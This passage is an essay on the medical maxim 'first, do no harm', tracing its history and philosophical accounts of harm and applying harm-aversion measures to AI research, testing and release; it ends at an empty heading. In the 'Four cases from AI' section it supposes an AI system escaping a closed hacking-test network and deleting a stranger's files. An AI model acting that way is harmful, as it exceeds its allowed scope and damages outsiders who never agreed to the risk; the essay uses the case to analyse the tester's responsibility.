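# "First, do no harm" in AI safety work, and the case for a Hippocratic oath for AI researchers

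## The maxim, the oath and what medicine made of them

"First, do no harm" is a maxim of medical ethics, which doctors often quote in Latin as *primum non nocere*. It is a reminder that treatment can leave a patient worse off than the illness would have. Some scientists and engineers want a similar rule, or an oath like the physician's, for people who study, test, build or release artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A do-no-harm rule gives avoiding harm more weight than producing an equal amount of good. It can be absolute, so that no benefit justifies a harm, or it can allow harm when the benefit is large enough.

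AI safety research is work meant to make AI systems less likely to cause harm. Some researchers look for training methods that get a system to do what its developers intend. Others study the inner workings of a trained system, or "model", to find out why it behaves as it does. Others test a model's capabilities, meaning what it can do, safely or not. They might check, for instance, whether it can break into a company's network. A developer releases a model by letting outsiders use it. The developer can keep the model on its own computers and sell access, which it can later withdraw, or it can publish the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. Once the weights are published, anyone can copy and run the model, and nobody can withdraw it.

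Doctors have argued over their own maxim for two centuries, and the popular account of where it came from is mostly wrong.

### The oath and the *Epidemics*

The physician Robert Shmerling writes in Harvard Health's *First, do no harm* that, contrary to popular belief, the phrase is not in the Hippocratic oath and not every new doctor swears the oath. Some medical schools use a different pledge or none.

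*The Hippocratic Oath*, which Michael North translated for the US National Library of Medicine in 2002, is a short Greek text of unknown authorship, probably from the fourth century BCE. The new physician swears by Apollo and other healing gods to treat his teacher as a parent and to teach the art to his teacher's sons without a fee. He will give nobody a lethal drug, will leave surgery to those trained in it, even when a patient suffers from stones, and will keep patients' secrets. In the sentence about diet, he promises diets that benefit his patients, as far as he can judge, and then adds, "I will do no harm or injustice to them." The sentence puts benefit before harm and does not include the word "first".

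The nearest ancient wording is in the first book of the *Epidemics*, another text traditionally credited to Hippocrates. In the translation that Shmerling quotes, the physician should have two aims, "to do good or to do no harm". Jones, in *The Hippocratic Oath III*, prefers a version with "or at least to do no harm", and concludes that helping comes first and that avoiding harm is what remains when a doctor cannot help. Shmerling sees no clear priority either way. The Greek has a plain "or", which slightly favors Shmerling. Neither of them puts avoiding harm first. According to an editor's note on LeCroy's *The Lie of Primum non Nocere* (2001), Albert Jonsen, an American bioethicist who studied the passage, also found nothing in the Greek to support the word *primum* ("first").

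### Where "first" came from

Auguste François Chomel, a Paris physician who died in 1858, apparently taught the modern order of priorities orally. In 1844, the American physician Elisha Bartlett reported Chomel's "golden axiom" that the first law of therapeutics is not to do harm and the second is to do good. Worthington Hooker repeated it in English in *Physician and Patient* (1847). By 1874, when a medical journal published the short notice *Medical Maxims*, Chomel's rule was considered a classic.

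In 1860 the English physician Thomas Inman attacked the principle of "doing evil to the constitution that good may come", in a passage reprinted in Aronson's *When I use a word . . . . The Precautionary Principle*. So that nobody would dismiss his opinion as new-fangled, Inman credited the Latin motto *primum est ut non nocere* to Thomas Sydenham, a celebrated seventeenth-century English physician. Smith (2005), in *Origin and Uses of Primum Non Nocere*, traced the phrase to this attribution and no further back, and Jones, among others, accepted the nineteenth-century date.

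Thomas Morris, a writer on medical history, later searched a much larger stock of digitized books. In *Do no harm*, he reports that he found no use of the phrase in Sydenham but many before Inman. The earliest in a medical book is from 1814, when Alexis Boyer, Napoleon's surgeon, wrote that operating on a cataract too soon broke "the first precept of the art: primum non nocere". Morris also found a much older model outside medicine. Lactantius, a Christian author of the early fourth century, wrote in a passage on justice that the first thing is to do no harm and the next is to do good.

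Boyer's book came out 46 years before Inman's, so the maxim can't date from 1860. Morris has weaker grounds for concluding that the maxim is Hippocratic after all. Morris argues that Lactantius probably knew the *Epidemics* and borrowed from it, but that is a guess about his reading. It also doesn't explain the disputed word "first", because the *Epidemics*, unlike Lactantius, doesn't put avoiding harm first. Richard Suss, a physician, argued in *First Do No Harm Is Proverbial, Not Hippocratic* (2024) that the saying grew out of ordinary speech, and that helping has priority in both Greek texts. Lactantius's sentence, which is about Christian justice, fits that account at least as well as it fits Morris's.

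The early surgical uses of the maxim forbid little. Boyer was advising surgeons on when to operate on cataracts and did not object to the operation itself. Charles Deval, who cited Boyer in 1838, would not operate on a cataract in one eye while the other eye was sound, because surgeons could not yet control infection and the patient had more to lose than to gain. The historian David Wootton, whose book prompted Morris's search, argues that physicians on the whole did more harm than good until the 1860s. Longo and Armitage (2025), two critics of the maxim, accept in *Primum succurrere; first hasten to help* that it was reasonable to put avoiding harm first while most treatments had no proven effect. When a treatment's expected benefit is close to zero, a rule against harm and a comparison of harms with benefits lead to the same decision, but they can lead to different ones once treatments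 work.

### Non-maleficence, beneficence and net benefit

The philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress gave the idea its standard modern form in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979). They set out four principles for medicine: respect for autonomy (a person's right to make their own decisions), non-maleficence (the duty not to inflict harm), beneficence (the duty to do good) and justice. Each is a *prima facie* duty, a term from the English philosopher W. D. Ross, which means that it binds a doctor unless it conflicts with another duty. The doctor then has to choose between them, and Beauchamp and Childress offer no fixed ranking to settle the choice.

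Sources differ on whether the principles start with equal weight. *Teaching seven principles for public health ethics*, a curriculum based on the Beauchamp and Childress model, starts every principle at equal weight. Nikolic (2026), in *Beyond Primum Non Nocere*, reads Beauchamp and Childress as treating the duty not to inflict harm as generally stricter than the duty to confer benefits, though never as absolute. Jones points out that they always discuss non-maleficence before beneficence, but this is weak evidence, since one has to come first. The readings are compatible if avoiding harm tends to outweigh conferring benefits but no rule requires it to do so in a given case.

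*Medical ethics and the trolley Problem* goes further and makes non-maleficence the most important principle. In its example, a patient with minor pain asks for a massive dose of morphine. The doctor must refuse, it argues, because avoiding harm outranks the patient's autonomy. The example may show this, but it doesn't show that avoiding harm outranks doing good. The dose would do far more harm than good, so a doctor who simply added up the consequences would refuse too.

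Raanan Gillon, a British general practitioner, brought the four principles to many doctors. In *Medical ethics* (1994), he argues that anyone who tries to help other people risks harming them, so doctors must consider beneficence and non-maleficence together and aim for net benefit with as little harm as possible. That judgement depends on the patient's own values and on probability, since a small chance of death counts for less than a large one. Gillon still keeps the two principles separate because they cover different people. Doctors have a duty not to harm anyone, but their duty to help is to their patients, and they have no general duty to help everybody.

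Jonsen had already taken the maxim apart in the late 1970s. "Do no harm", in Jonsen's analysis, marks medicine as a moral enterprise and implies a duty of due care, and due care in turn involves both a risk-benefit ratio and a benefit-detriment equation. The labels are dry, and cases from other writers help to fill them in:

- **Moral enterprise.** A doctor who enrolls a patient in a dangerous experiment without consent has wronged that patient, even if the patient comes out unhurt. Jones notes that the oath has one Greek word for damage and another for injustice. The ban on damage is a rule of thumb, Jones argues, while the ban on injustice has no exceptions.
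- **Due care.** A doctor who gives a patient the wrong drug through negligence has failed in it.
- **Risk-benefit ratio.** LeCroy, a family doctor in Texas, treated a man with gentamicin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys. The man's kidneys failed, and he came off dialysis only after three months. A harm of this sort may or may not happen, so the doctor has to judge the odds beforehand, and a bad result does not prove that the judgment was bad.
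- **Benefit-detriment equation.** Some losses are certain and come with the benefit. A mastectomy removes the breast along with the cancer. One woman will count the operation as a clear gain, as Gillon observes, and another may find the loss so grave that even a longer life does not make up for it.

Only the first of these looks like a prohibition. The other three allow a doctor to cause harm, as long as the doctor takes care and has good enough reasons.

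### Why no doctor follows the maxim to the letter

A surgeon cuts into healthy tissue to reach diseased tissue. Chemotherapy poisons cancer cells along with healthy cells that divide quickly. Shmerling adds that a doctor who took "first, do no harm" literally could not order a blood test, because the needle hurts and can leave a bruise.

Longo and Armitage, who treat lymphoma, recall the argument over MOPP, a drug combination for Hodgkin lymphoma. Critics objected that it caused acute myeloid leukemia in about 5% of long-term survivors. Vincent DeVita, a pioneer of curative chemotherapy, replied that it was better to die of leukemia tomorrow than of Hodgkin's disease today. Oncologists also accept more harm when a cure is more likely. Longo and Armitage say most would set a lower maximum dose for a patient with metastatic pancreatic cancer, whom they do not expect to cure, than for one with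 acute leukemia.

Nikolic distinguishes a complication from an injury that is itself the treatment. A wire piercing a blood vessel during an imaging procedure is a complication, but when a radiologist blocks a tumor's blood supply, killing the tissue is the purpose of the procedure. Nikolic also argues that a doctor should compare a treatment with the likely course of the untreated disease, since perfect health is not an option. Doing nothing then has its own expected harms, so the doctor is always choosing among harms. The choice is easier to defend because the patient who bears the injury is normally the one who stands to gain from it, and the patient can refuse. People harmed by an AI system will often have neither protection.

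Doctors call harm caused by the treatment or the healer *iatrogenic*, from the Greek word for a physician. The leukemias after MOPP and the kidney failure of LeCroy's patient were both iatrogenic. By extension, the word covers harm caused by a safety measure. Jones describes nurses who would not feed a patient by mouth because a therapist had reported a serious risk of choking. The patient wanted to eat and had refused a feeding tube, and would have starved if the nurses had kept to their precaution.

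### Should doctors keep it?

LeCroy calls the maxim a lie and wants the profession to abandon it. Doctors silently translate it into "may the benefits outweigh the risks", but many patients and, LeCroy says, all malpractice lawyers take it literally, so any bad outcome looks like proof of wrongdoing. *Stop saying first do no harm*, a post on the emergency-medicine blog First10EM, complains that the slogan creates an expectation of perfection in medical culture and makes harm taboo. Longo and Armitage object that a doctor can be sure of doing no harm only by doing nothing, and propose replacing the maxim with *primum succurrere*, "first, hasten to help".

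Shmerling argues that the maxim gives little guidance where a doctor might want some. A doctor who can treat strep throat with a safe, effective drug doesn't need it, and when back pain has no known cause, nobody can tell in advance which course will do no harm. Jones objects on more philosophical grounds that a harm is the loss or frustration of some good, so a doctor has to know the good that medicine aims at before the word "harm" means anything. Jones concludes that helping the sick has to come first. This seems right about the purpose of medicine, but it doesn't settle how much weight a harm should get once doctor and patient both know what they are aiming at.

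Defenders of the maxim mostly concede that it can't be taken literally. Lewis Stimson, an American surgeon whom Aronson quotes, wrote in 1879 that it was not meant "to reduce us to the rank of simple spectators" but to push doctors toward better diagnosis and greater skill. Rohlfsen, in *Primum Non Nocere*, says that nobody should endorse a reading that rules out amputating a limb to save a life. Rohlfsen takes "first" to mean foundational, and the foundation is that doctors make mistakes. The inventor of lobotomy won a Nobel Prize in 1949, and harmful practices can last for decades before doctors reverse them. Rohlfsen suggests "first, look for error" as an improvement. Nikolic treats the principle as a burden of proof. A doctor who intends to injure a patient must show that the good is proportionate, that no gentler option exists and that the patient consents.

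Some of the better evidence for the defense comes from the critics at First10EM, who complain that doctors discount harms and talk up benefits even when the two are evenly balanced. Their examples include antibiotics for ear infections and acid-suppressing drugs for acute bleeding in the gut, which doctors still prescribe widely despite no evidence of benefit and some signs of harm. The list is one blog's selection and doesn't measure how common the problem is. But if doctors do have this bias, a habit of giving harm extra weight would offset it and bring them closer to the net benefit that Gillon asks for. Someone can accept this argument about biased judgment and still deny that a harm matters more than an equal benefit.

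## What counts as doing harm

A rule that gives extra weight to harm needs a way to distinguish harming someone from failing to benefit them. Most definitions of harm compare how a person fares with how they fare in some other situation, called the baseline. Philosophers disagree about which baseline to use, and the choice often determines whether an act counts as harmful.

### Worse off than otherwise

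According to the counterfactual comparative account, the most widely accepted definition of harm, an act harms someone if that person would have been better off had the act not happened. In *Harm*, Hanna (2015) says an event harms someone overall if that person is better off in the most similar possible world where the event doesn't happen. Hanna distinguishes overall harm from *pro tanto* harm, which is harm in one respect. Invasive surgery that saves a patient's life is harmful in one respect but beneficial overall.

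Joel Feinberg, an American legal philosopher, defined harm as a setback to a person's interests, meaning the separate components of that person's good, such as health or a minimal income. An earthquake can cause enormous harm in the ordinary sense, Feinberg notes, but only human beings can "invade" an interest, and the law is usually concerned with invasions. Perry (2003), in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, sets out Feinberg's five conditions for saying that one person, A, harms another, B:

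1. A acts, or fails to act.
2. A intends the bad result, or is negligent or reckless about the risk to B.
3. A has no excuse or justification.
4. A's conduct has an adverse effect on B's interests.
5. A's conduct violates B's rights.

Perry's definition of harm requires only conduct and an adverse effect, not fault, a violated right or a lack of justification. Fault and violated rights may matter for blame or for damages in court, but a careful driver who injures a pedestrian has still harmed the pedestrian. Perry's definition also suits a do-no-harm rule better. If only unjustified acts can count as harm, then "do no harm" forbids only acts that were already wrong, and a company would have to decide whether a release was justified before it could say whether the release harmed anyone.

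Feinberg still needs a baseline to say when an effect is adverse. He prefers to compare how B fares after the act with how B would have fared without it, rather than with how B fared before. This brings his account close to the counterfactual one. If kidnappers hold a model until she has missed a beauty contest that would have won her a million dollars, he argues, they have harmed her even though she is no worse off than before. A negligent doctor's treatment may improve a patient's condition, but less than competent treatment would have. The patient is then better off than before and than with no treatment, so Feinberg can call this a harm only by comparing it with what the doctor should have done.

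### When someone else would have done it anyway

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) gives an example of what philosophers call pre-emption. Alice robs Bob of his golf clubs, but if she had not, Eve would have robbed him a moment later. Bob would have lost the clubs either way, so according to the counterfactual account Alice has not harmed him, which seems absurd.

A Wisconsin court faced a similar problem in a 1927 case that Perry discusses. Two separate fires joined and burned down a house, and either fire alone would have destroyed it. Under the counterfactual test, neither fire harmed the owner. Comparing the owner's position before and after the fires gives the right answer, and Perry prefers that baseline in general. But neither baseline implies that the kidnapped model was harmed if a rival gang was going to seize her anyway, since she is no worse off than before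 and would have missed the contest in any case. Feinberg nonetheless thinks it obvious that the kidnappers harmed her.

Hanna defends the counterfactual account using the idea of *pro tanto* harm. If a man dies of a heart attack just before a cannonball would have killed him, the heart attack does him no overall harm, but it harms him in one respect, because it belongs to a group of events that together deprive him of his future. Hanna finds another case harder, in which a man in a rage chokes a philosopher, and only his anger-management training stops him from dismembering the philosopher instead. On the simple counterfactual account, the choking benefited the philosopher, because he would otherwise have been dismembered. Hanna's solution is to compare a free act with the closest world in which the agent doesn't freely perform an act of that type. In this case, that is a world in which the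 man leaves the philosopher alone.

By the same reasoning, an AI company could not excuse a dangerous release by pointing out that it had nearly released something worse. It could still excuse the release by pointing to a rival that was about to release the same thing, because Hanna's revision changes the verdict only when the same agent would have done the worse act. If someone else would have acted, Hanna still finds no overall harm.

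Richens and colleagues instead measure only the direct effect of Alice's robbery. They compare what happened with a case in which Alice doesn't rob Bob and Eve still does nothing. Bob keeps his clubs in that case, so Alice harmed him. The same calculation gives a strange answer in another of their examples, where Eve has captured Bob and is about to torture him to death. Alice is too far away to rescue him, so she shoots him to spare him the pain. The direct effect of the shot is Bob's death, but its total effect is that he dies less painfully than he otherwise would have. Their mathematics can calculate either direct or total harm, but Richens and colleagues conclude that the two are different and that anyone who asks whether Alice harmed Bob has to say which they mean.

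Immerman's *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem* says the problem is serious enough that some philosophers have suggested abandoning the notion of harm. That seems too drastic for most of life, where there is no second thief who would steal if the first didn't. But competing AI companies are often in something like Alice's position, so the problem matters more for them than for doctors.

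### Failing to benefit

The counterfactual account can also count too many acts as harmful. In an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him. Bradley objects that Batman only failed to benefit Robin. *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account* (2022) lists examples of this kind among the most serious challenges to the account.

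Hanna answers that the account doesn't count every failure to benefit someone as a harm. If Batman considers giving Robin the Batmobile and decides against it, the closest world without that decision may be one in which he never considered it, and Robin doesn't get the Batmobile there either. The golf clubs are different because Batman was going to give them to Robin. Hanna accepts that Batman harmed Robin by changing his mind, though only a little.

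Richens and colleagues instead judge harm against a default action, which anyone asking about harm must name first. If Alice owes Bob nothing, the default is that she keeps her golf clubs, so keeping them does him no harm. If she is a shop clerk and Bob has already paid for them, the default is that she hands them over, so keeping them harms him. Similarly, a doctor who neglects to give a patient the standard treatment harms the patient, while a passing stranger who does nothing only fails to help.

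These verdicts seem right, but they depend mostly on the duties of the clerk and the doctor. The baseline already includes a judgment about what people owe each other, so the definition can't tell us what they owe. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general method for choosing the default. Two people who agree on every fact about an AI company's conduct can therefore disagree about whether it did harm, if only one of them thinks the company had a duty to act.

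### Doing harm and allowing it

The American philosopher James Rachels devised the standard pair of cases in 1975. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bathtub. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Smith does the harm and Jones allows it, although each boy would have lived if the man had acted differently. Rachels used the pair to argue that killing is in itself no worse than letting die, which many philosophers dispute.

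The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* reviews several ways to distinguish doing harm from allowing it. The philosopher Philippa Foot looked at the sequence of events that leads to the injury. In her account, a person does harm by starting the sequence, or by keeping it going when it would otherwise have stopped. A person allows harm by removing a barrier that would have stopped the sequence, or by declining to step in.

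The difference between doing harm and allowing it does not depend on whether a person moves or on what they intend. An actor can spoil a performance by failing to turn up, and a donor who telephones a lawyer to cancel a payment may be letting a child starve. A driver who runs someone over by accident has killed that person, but a man who watches a child drown in order to inherit a fortune has let the child die, even though he did so on purpose.

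It also gives a clearer answer about pre-emption than the counterfactual account does. In an example by Frances Howard-Snyder, Franz, an SS officer, tortures a prisoner to death, and his colleague Hans would have done the same if Franz had stayed home sick. Franz still did the killing, so we can know who did a harm without knowing what would have happened otherwise.

### Causing, risking and enabling

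"Do no harm" sounds like a rule against causing harm, but people also use it to object to risking harm and to helping someone else cause it. The three need separate treatment.

Suppose a poisoner puts a dose in someone's food that has an 80% chance of killing them, and the victim survives with no ill effects. The poisoner imposed a serious risk but did not make the victim worse off, and so did no harm on the counterfactual account. The poisoner would then have broken no rule against causing harm, but only by luck. Such a rule would also give little guidance beforehand, when nobody knows the outcome. A usable rule has to cover risks, but it also needs a limit on how large a risk is acceptable, because an absolute ban on risk would forbid driving a car. In Feinberg's scheme, a person who ignored a risk is at fault for the harm that follows, but the risk is not itself the harm.

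Enabling harm, by removing a barrier that protects someone from it, is harder to classify as doing or allowing. If someone jumps from a burning building toward a firefighter's net and an enemy pulls the net away, the enemy seems to have killed them. A doctor who takes one patient off a respirator to save five others also removes a barrier between a person and death, but this seems more like letting the patient die. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers count every such removal as doing harm, some count every one as allowing it, and others, including Jeff McMahan, decide case by case. For McMahan, someone who withdraws protection merely allows harm if they provided the protection themselves and it either needs their continuing effort or is not yet working.

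Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland, among others, treat enabling harm as a category distinct from doing and allowing it. On their view, an enabler's act is relevant to the harm, but no complete causal process runs from the act to the victim. They hold that people should sacrifice more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid merely allowing it, and more still to avoid doing it. Most examples of enabling involve physical barriers, but the idea extends naturally to publishing dangerous knowledge. Publication removes the barrier of ignorance, and another person must then decide to use the knowledge before anyone is injured.

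### Four cases from AI

Suppose a tester gives an AI system a hacking exercise on a closed practice network, and the system gets out and deletes a stranger's files. On the counterfactual account, the tester did harm because the stranger would have been better off without the test, unless the files were about to disappear anyway. Feinberg's full list also requires that the tester was at least negligent. Even if nothing had gone wrong, the tester would have imposed a risk on outsiders who had not agreed to it.

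Whether the tester *did* the harm or enabled it depends partly on whether the AI system counts as a tool or a separate agent. Fiona Woollard, whose argument the encyclopedia summarizes, thinks the answer for designers and users of machines depends on norms and conventions that don't exist yet. Treating the system as a tool seems more sensible for now, because otherwise testers could shift responsibility onto software that can't bear it.

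The tester may also notice the break-in while there is still time to stop it. This resembles a poisoner who has put a lethal dose in a teapot and can still warn the drinker. Intuitively, the poisoner must give the warning even if that means leaving five strangers to drown. He would not have to if staying silent were just another case of allowing harm. Similarly, a tester who lets the intrusion run has a stronger duty to stop it than a bystander who sees it.

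Suppose that a researcher publishes a training method, and another company later uses it to build a dangerous model that injures people. On the counterfactual account, the researcher harmed those people only if they would have been better off without the publication, which is probably not the case if somebody else would have published the method a month later. Feinberg would ask whether the researcher was careless about a foreseeable risk. On Foot's view, a researcher who only removes an obstacle allows the harm, while philosophers who count every removal as a doing would say that the researcher did the harm. Barry and Øverland's category fits best, because the researcher is more involved than a bystander and less involved than the company.

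Suppose a researcher keeps a useful safety method private, and an accident follows that the method would have prevented. On the doing-and-allowing distinction, the researcher allowed the harm. The counterfactual account is less clear. If the researcher was about to publish and then decided not to, Hanna's reasoning implies that the change of mind harmed the victims. If the researcher never thought of publishing, the reasoning probably doesn't imply that they harmed anyone. With the baseline that Richens and colleagues use, the answer depends on whether the researcher had a duty to share the method, perhaps because a public grant required it. Feinberg's list includes omissions, but only those that violate a right. On McMahan's test, a researcher who stops maintaining a safety service for other laboratories may only be allowing harm, but one who forces those laboratories to delete a finished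 tool they run themselves is doing harm.

Finally, suppose that a company's product injures ten people and saves a hundred who would otherwise have died. The counterfactual account applies to each person separately, so the company has benefited the hundred and harmed the ten, except for any of the ten who would have suffered as badly without the product. Under this account, one person's gain doesn't cancel another's loss, so subtracting ten from a hundred requires a further principle. Under Feinberg's full list, the company could reply that saving so many people justified the release. The company does harm to the ten by releasing the product, but it would have allowed the hundred to die by withholding it.

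If nobody can tell in advance who will be among the ten, releasing the product may lower everyone's chance of injury, even though it will injure some of them. A rule against imposing extra risk would then permit the release, but an absolute rule against causing injuries would still forbid it.

### Specifying harm in advance

A designer who wanted an AI system to avoid harm would have to settle questions like these before the system met them. Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that nobody can do so completely. Imagine a true classification, O, that labels every possible situation as harmful or harmless. A specification, I, holds everything that the designers have told the system about harm, whether through rules or through examples. The entropy H(O) measures, in bits, how uncertain the correct label is before anyone consults the specification. The mutual information I(O; I) measures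 how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young's theorem is that some always remains:

I(O; I) < H(O)

Young only sketches a proof. The true classification lies outside the specification, so it contains information that the specification lacks. A perfect specification would lack none of this information, because it would determine the classification completely, so no specification is perfect. In Young's numerical illustration, the labels for 1,000 decisions about which patients to treat first have an entropy of 0.8 bits and the system captures 0.4 bits, so half of the uncertainty remains.

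Young's proof sketch assumes what it needs to prove. A record can capture a fact perfectly even when the fact lies outside the record. For example, the result of a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a written note of the result removes all of that uncertainty, although the coin is not in the note. Young proposes to estimate H(O) from how much people disagree about harm, but people can disagree about a question that has a definite answer. Young concedes that the proof rests on assumptions that others could challenge, and that sorting everything into harmful or harmless is a simplification.

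Young does give good reasons for a weaker claim, that we should not rely on a finished list of harms. Young describes a medical system that must choose between five patients with moderate injuries and one with severe injuries. Even if the system could predict every outcome, the instruction to minimize harm would not settle whether it should reduce the total or protect the person who stands to lose most. Some harms, such as bias in an algorithm, may also come to light only years after people start using a system. Young sensibly recommends systems that recognize their own uncertainty and stay under human oversight.

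They are weaker reasons for giving up a do-no-harm rule for people. Young acknowledges that doctors make life-and-death decisions without a complete definition of harm, but replies that AI systems act faster and on a larger scale, across every area of life, and are not inherently grounded in human values. That may be true of the systems, but the researchers who build and test them can use judgment as doctors do.

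### Preventing harm as the purpose of AI safety

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose in *What Is AI Safety?* that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They reject two narrower definitions, one that limits the field to catastrophes from future systems and one that treats it as a branch of safety engineering. Their definition includes work on bias, privacy and misinformation. It excludes some ethical questions about AI, such as who may legitimately hold power over others and how to do justice to people after an AI system has harmed them.

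They give two main reasons for the definition. It explains what the field's very different projects have in common, and it would help reduce harm because funders and governments would judge each project by how much harm it is likely to prevent. The first is persuasive, since a language model produces hate speech and bomb-making instructions for much the same reason, namely what was in its training data. The second is less persuasive. Ranking projects correctly by the harm they prevent would prevent a great deal of it, but funders have to guess, and a narrower focus might help them guess better.

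Harding and Kirk-Giannini also observe that safety research usually assumes that a given outcome is harmful and that researchers can measure it. The disputes over baselines show that this can be a large assumption. Their definition of AI safety depends on a project's aim, so a project can count as AI safety and still do harm. If a researcher tests a model to prevent a future attack and the test damages a stranger's computer, the project still has the right aim, but the researcher has broken a rule against causing harm.

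## How a do-no-harm rule differs from weighing costs and benefits

Cost-benefit reasoning means choosing the act with the best expected balance of good over bad, whoever causes the bad. A do-no-harm rule gives extra weight to the bad that the decision-maker causes. The two usually agree, because an act that harms many people tends to have a poor balance. They can disagree when one option does both more good and more harm than another. Richens and colleagues constructed a medical example in which the options have exactly the same balance and differ only in harm.

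### Two treatments with the same survival rate

A disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20% through an unpredictable allergic reaction.

Out of 100 patients who receive treatment 1, 60 are cured and half of the other 40 recover on their own, so 80 survive. Treatment 2 also leaves 80 alive. Survival rates alone give no reason to prefer either, but Richens and colleagues say doctors systematically favor treatment 1 because it never kills anyone who would have lived without it.

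To count the patients whom treatment 2 harms, we need to know how patients differ. Richens and colleagues assume three independent traits. Half of patients are robust enough to recover untreated, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. Treatment 1 fails only in patients who are resistant and not robust. They make up 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of all patients, and they would also have died without treatment. Treatment 2 kills every allergic patient, and half of those are robust. So 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% of all patients die from treatment 2 but would have lived without it.

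| Out of 100 patients | Live either way | Live only if treated | Die only if treated | Die either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 50 | 30 | 0 | 20 |
| Treatment 2 | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 |

Treatment 2 saves ten more patients than treatment 1, and it kills ten who would otherwise have lived.

### Measuring harm and benefit

Let U be a patient's utility, a number for how well things go for that patient. Here it is 1 for survival and 0 for death. Richens and colleagues compare the utility after an act with the utility the same patient would have had under the baseline, which in this example is no treatment:

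harm = max(0, U(baseline) − U(act))

benefit = max(0, U(act) − U(baseline))

The "max" means that a negative difference counts as zero, so a patient who gains has a harm of zero. Before acting, a doctor can average these quantities over everything that might happen. The expected harm, written E[harm], is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2.

The definition also applies after treatment, when the doctor knows the outcome but not what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a patient takes treatment 2 and dies. Half of the patients who die from treatment 2 were robust, so there is a 50% chance that this one would have lived without it, and the harm is 0.5. If a patient dies after treatment 1, the harm is zero.

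Richens and colleagues prove that the gain in expected utility always equals expected benefit minus expected harm:

E[U(act)] − E[U(baseline)] = E[benefit] − E[harm]

For any one patient, at most one of benefit and harm is above zero, and benefit minus harm is the change in that patient's utility. Averaging this difference over patients proves the theorem. The gain is 0.3 − 0 = 0.3 for treatment 1 and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 for treatment 2.

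It follows that someone who maximizes expected utility will accept any amount of extra harm in return for slightly more extra benefit. To change this, Richens and colleagues subtract a penalty from the utility:

V = U − λh

Here h is the harm and λ (lambda) is the decision-maker's harm aversion. Ordinary utility already counts each harm once, and λ adds extra weight. The decision-maker therefore needs at least 1 + λ units of expected benefit for each unit of expected harm.

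### From cost-benefit reasoning to an absolute ban

When λ is zero, the penalty disappears and only cost-benefit reasoning is left. Both treatments score 0.8, so the doctor has no reason to prefer either one.

Any finite λ above zero gives a weighted do-no-harm rule, which allows harm for a large enough benefit. Treatment 1 still scores 0.8, but treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so even a tiny λ favors treatment 1. As λ grows without limit, the rule becomes an absolute ban, because any act with some expected harm eventually scores below the baseline, which does no harm compared with itself.

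Avoiding harm costs nothing in this example, because treatment 1 saves as many people as treatment 2. Suppose instead that treatment 1 is unavailable and the alternative is a third treatment that never kills anyone but has a survival rate of only 78%. It beats treatment 2 when

0.78 > 0.8 − 0.1λ, that is, when λ > 0.2.

Out of 1,000 patients, treatment 2 saves 400 who would have died and kills 100 who would have lived. Treatment 3 saves 280 and kills nobody. A doctor who switches from treatment 2 to treatment 3 prevents 100 killings but saves 120 fewer people, so 20 more patients die overall. At λ = 0.2, each killing counts as much as 1.2 failures to save, and the two treatments tie.

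If treatment 2 is the only one available, the doctor compares 0.8 − 0.1λ with the 0.5 for leaving patients untreated. Treating them is better as long as λ is below 3, because the treatment saves four people for each one it kills. A doctor with a λ of 5 would withhold it, as would one who accepted an absolute ban, and fifty patients in every hundred would then die instead of twenty.

These thresholds also depend on the baseline. Suppose treatment 2 is already the standard treatment and a doctor gives treatment 1 instead. This harms the patients whom treatment 1 fails but treatment 2 would have cured, who make up 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of the total. Replacing treatment 1 with treatment 2 also harms 16%. A doctor with a positive λ would therefore stay with whichever treatment was already standard, so λ alone doesn't determine what a do-no-harm rule forbids.

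### Harm aversion is not risk aversion

Harm aversion differs from ordinary caution. Richens and colleagues illustrate the difference with the example of Alice, who has invested $80 and can expect a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by any number up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and return her $80.

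An assistant that maximizes Alice's expected return multiplies her investment by 20. If she would have lost $100, she now loses $2,000. A risk-averse assistant, which penalizes variation in the return, never makes the clever trade, even though that trade can only leave her better off. If it is averse enough, it cancels the investment, because it penalizes market swings even when it did not cause them. A harm-averse assistant never cancels the investment, and it makes the clever trade if λ, its degree of harm aversion, is high enough.

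In this case the harm-averse assistant also multiplies the investment by 20 unless λ is at least about 12, far above the values that mattered for the two treatments. This is because the expected benefit is about 13 times the expected harm. Harm aversion gives harm extra weight but doesn't limit how much one person can lose, so protecting Alice from ruin would require a separate rule about large losses.

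### A drug dose

Richens and colleagues also tried their method on aripiprazole, a drug doctors prescribe for schizophrenia and related disorders. They used a statistical model of how symptoms respond to the dose, which other researchers had fitted to data from several randomized trials, and took a dose of zero as the baseline. The best dose was 19.3 mg a day with λ at zero and 17.3 mg with λ at 100. They found that lowering the dose from 19.3 mg could reduce the expected harm by 90% while losing only 2% of the effect. A smaller reduction in the dose would halve the expected harm and lose 0.2% of the effect.

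The paper concludes that ignoring harm will often result in "extreme harm values", but its percentages are relative to a very small amount of harm. With the parameters it lists, the average improvement at 19.3 mg is about 10.4 points on the symptom scale, and the expected harm is about 0.005 points. This is why it takes a λ of 100 to move the dose by two milligrams. The model also counts only worse symptoms as harm and ignores side effects, which are often a doctor's main reason for lowering a dose. The result does support the more modest claim that a harm-averse doctor can prescribe a milligram less than the best dose with very little loss of benefit.

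### What a trial cannot show

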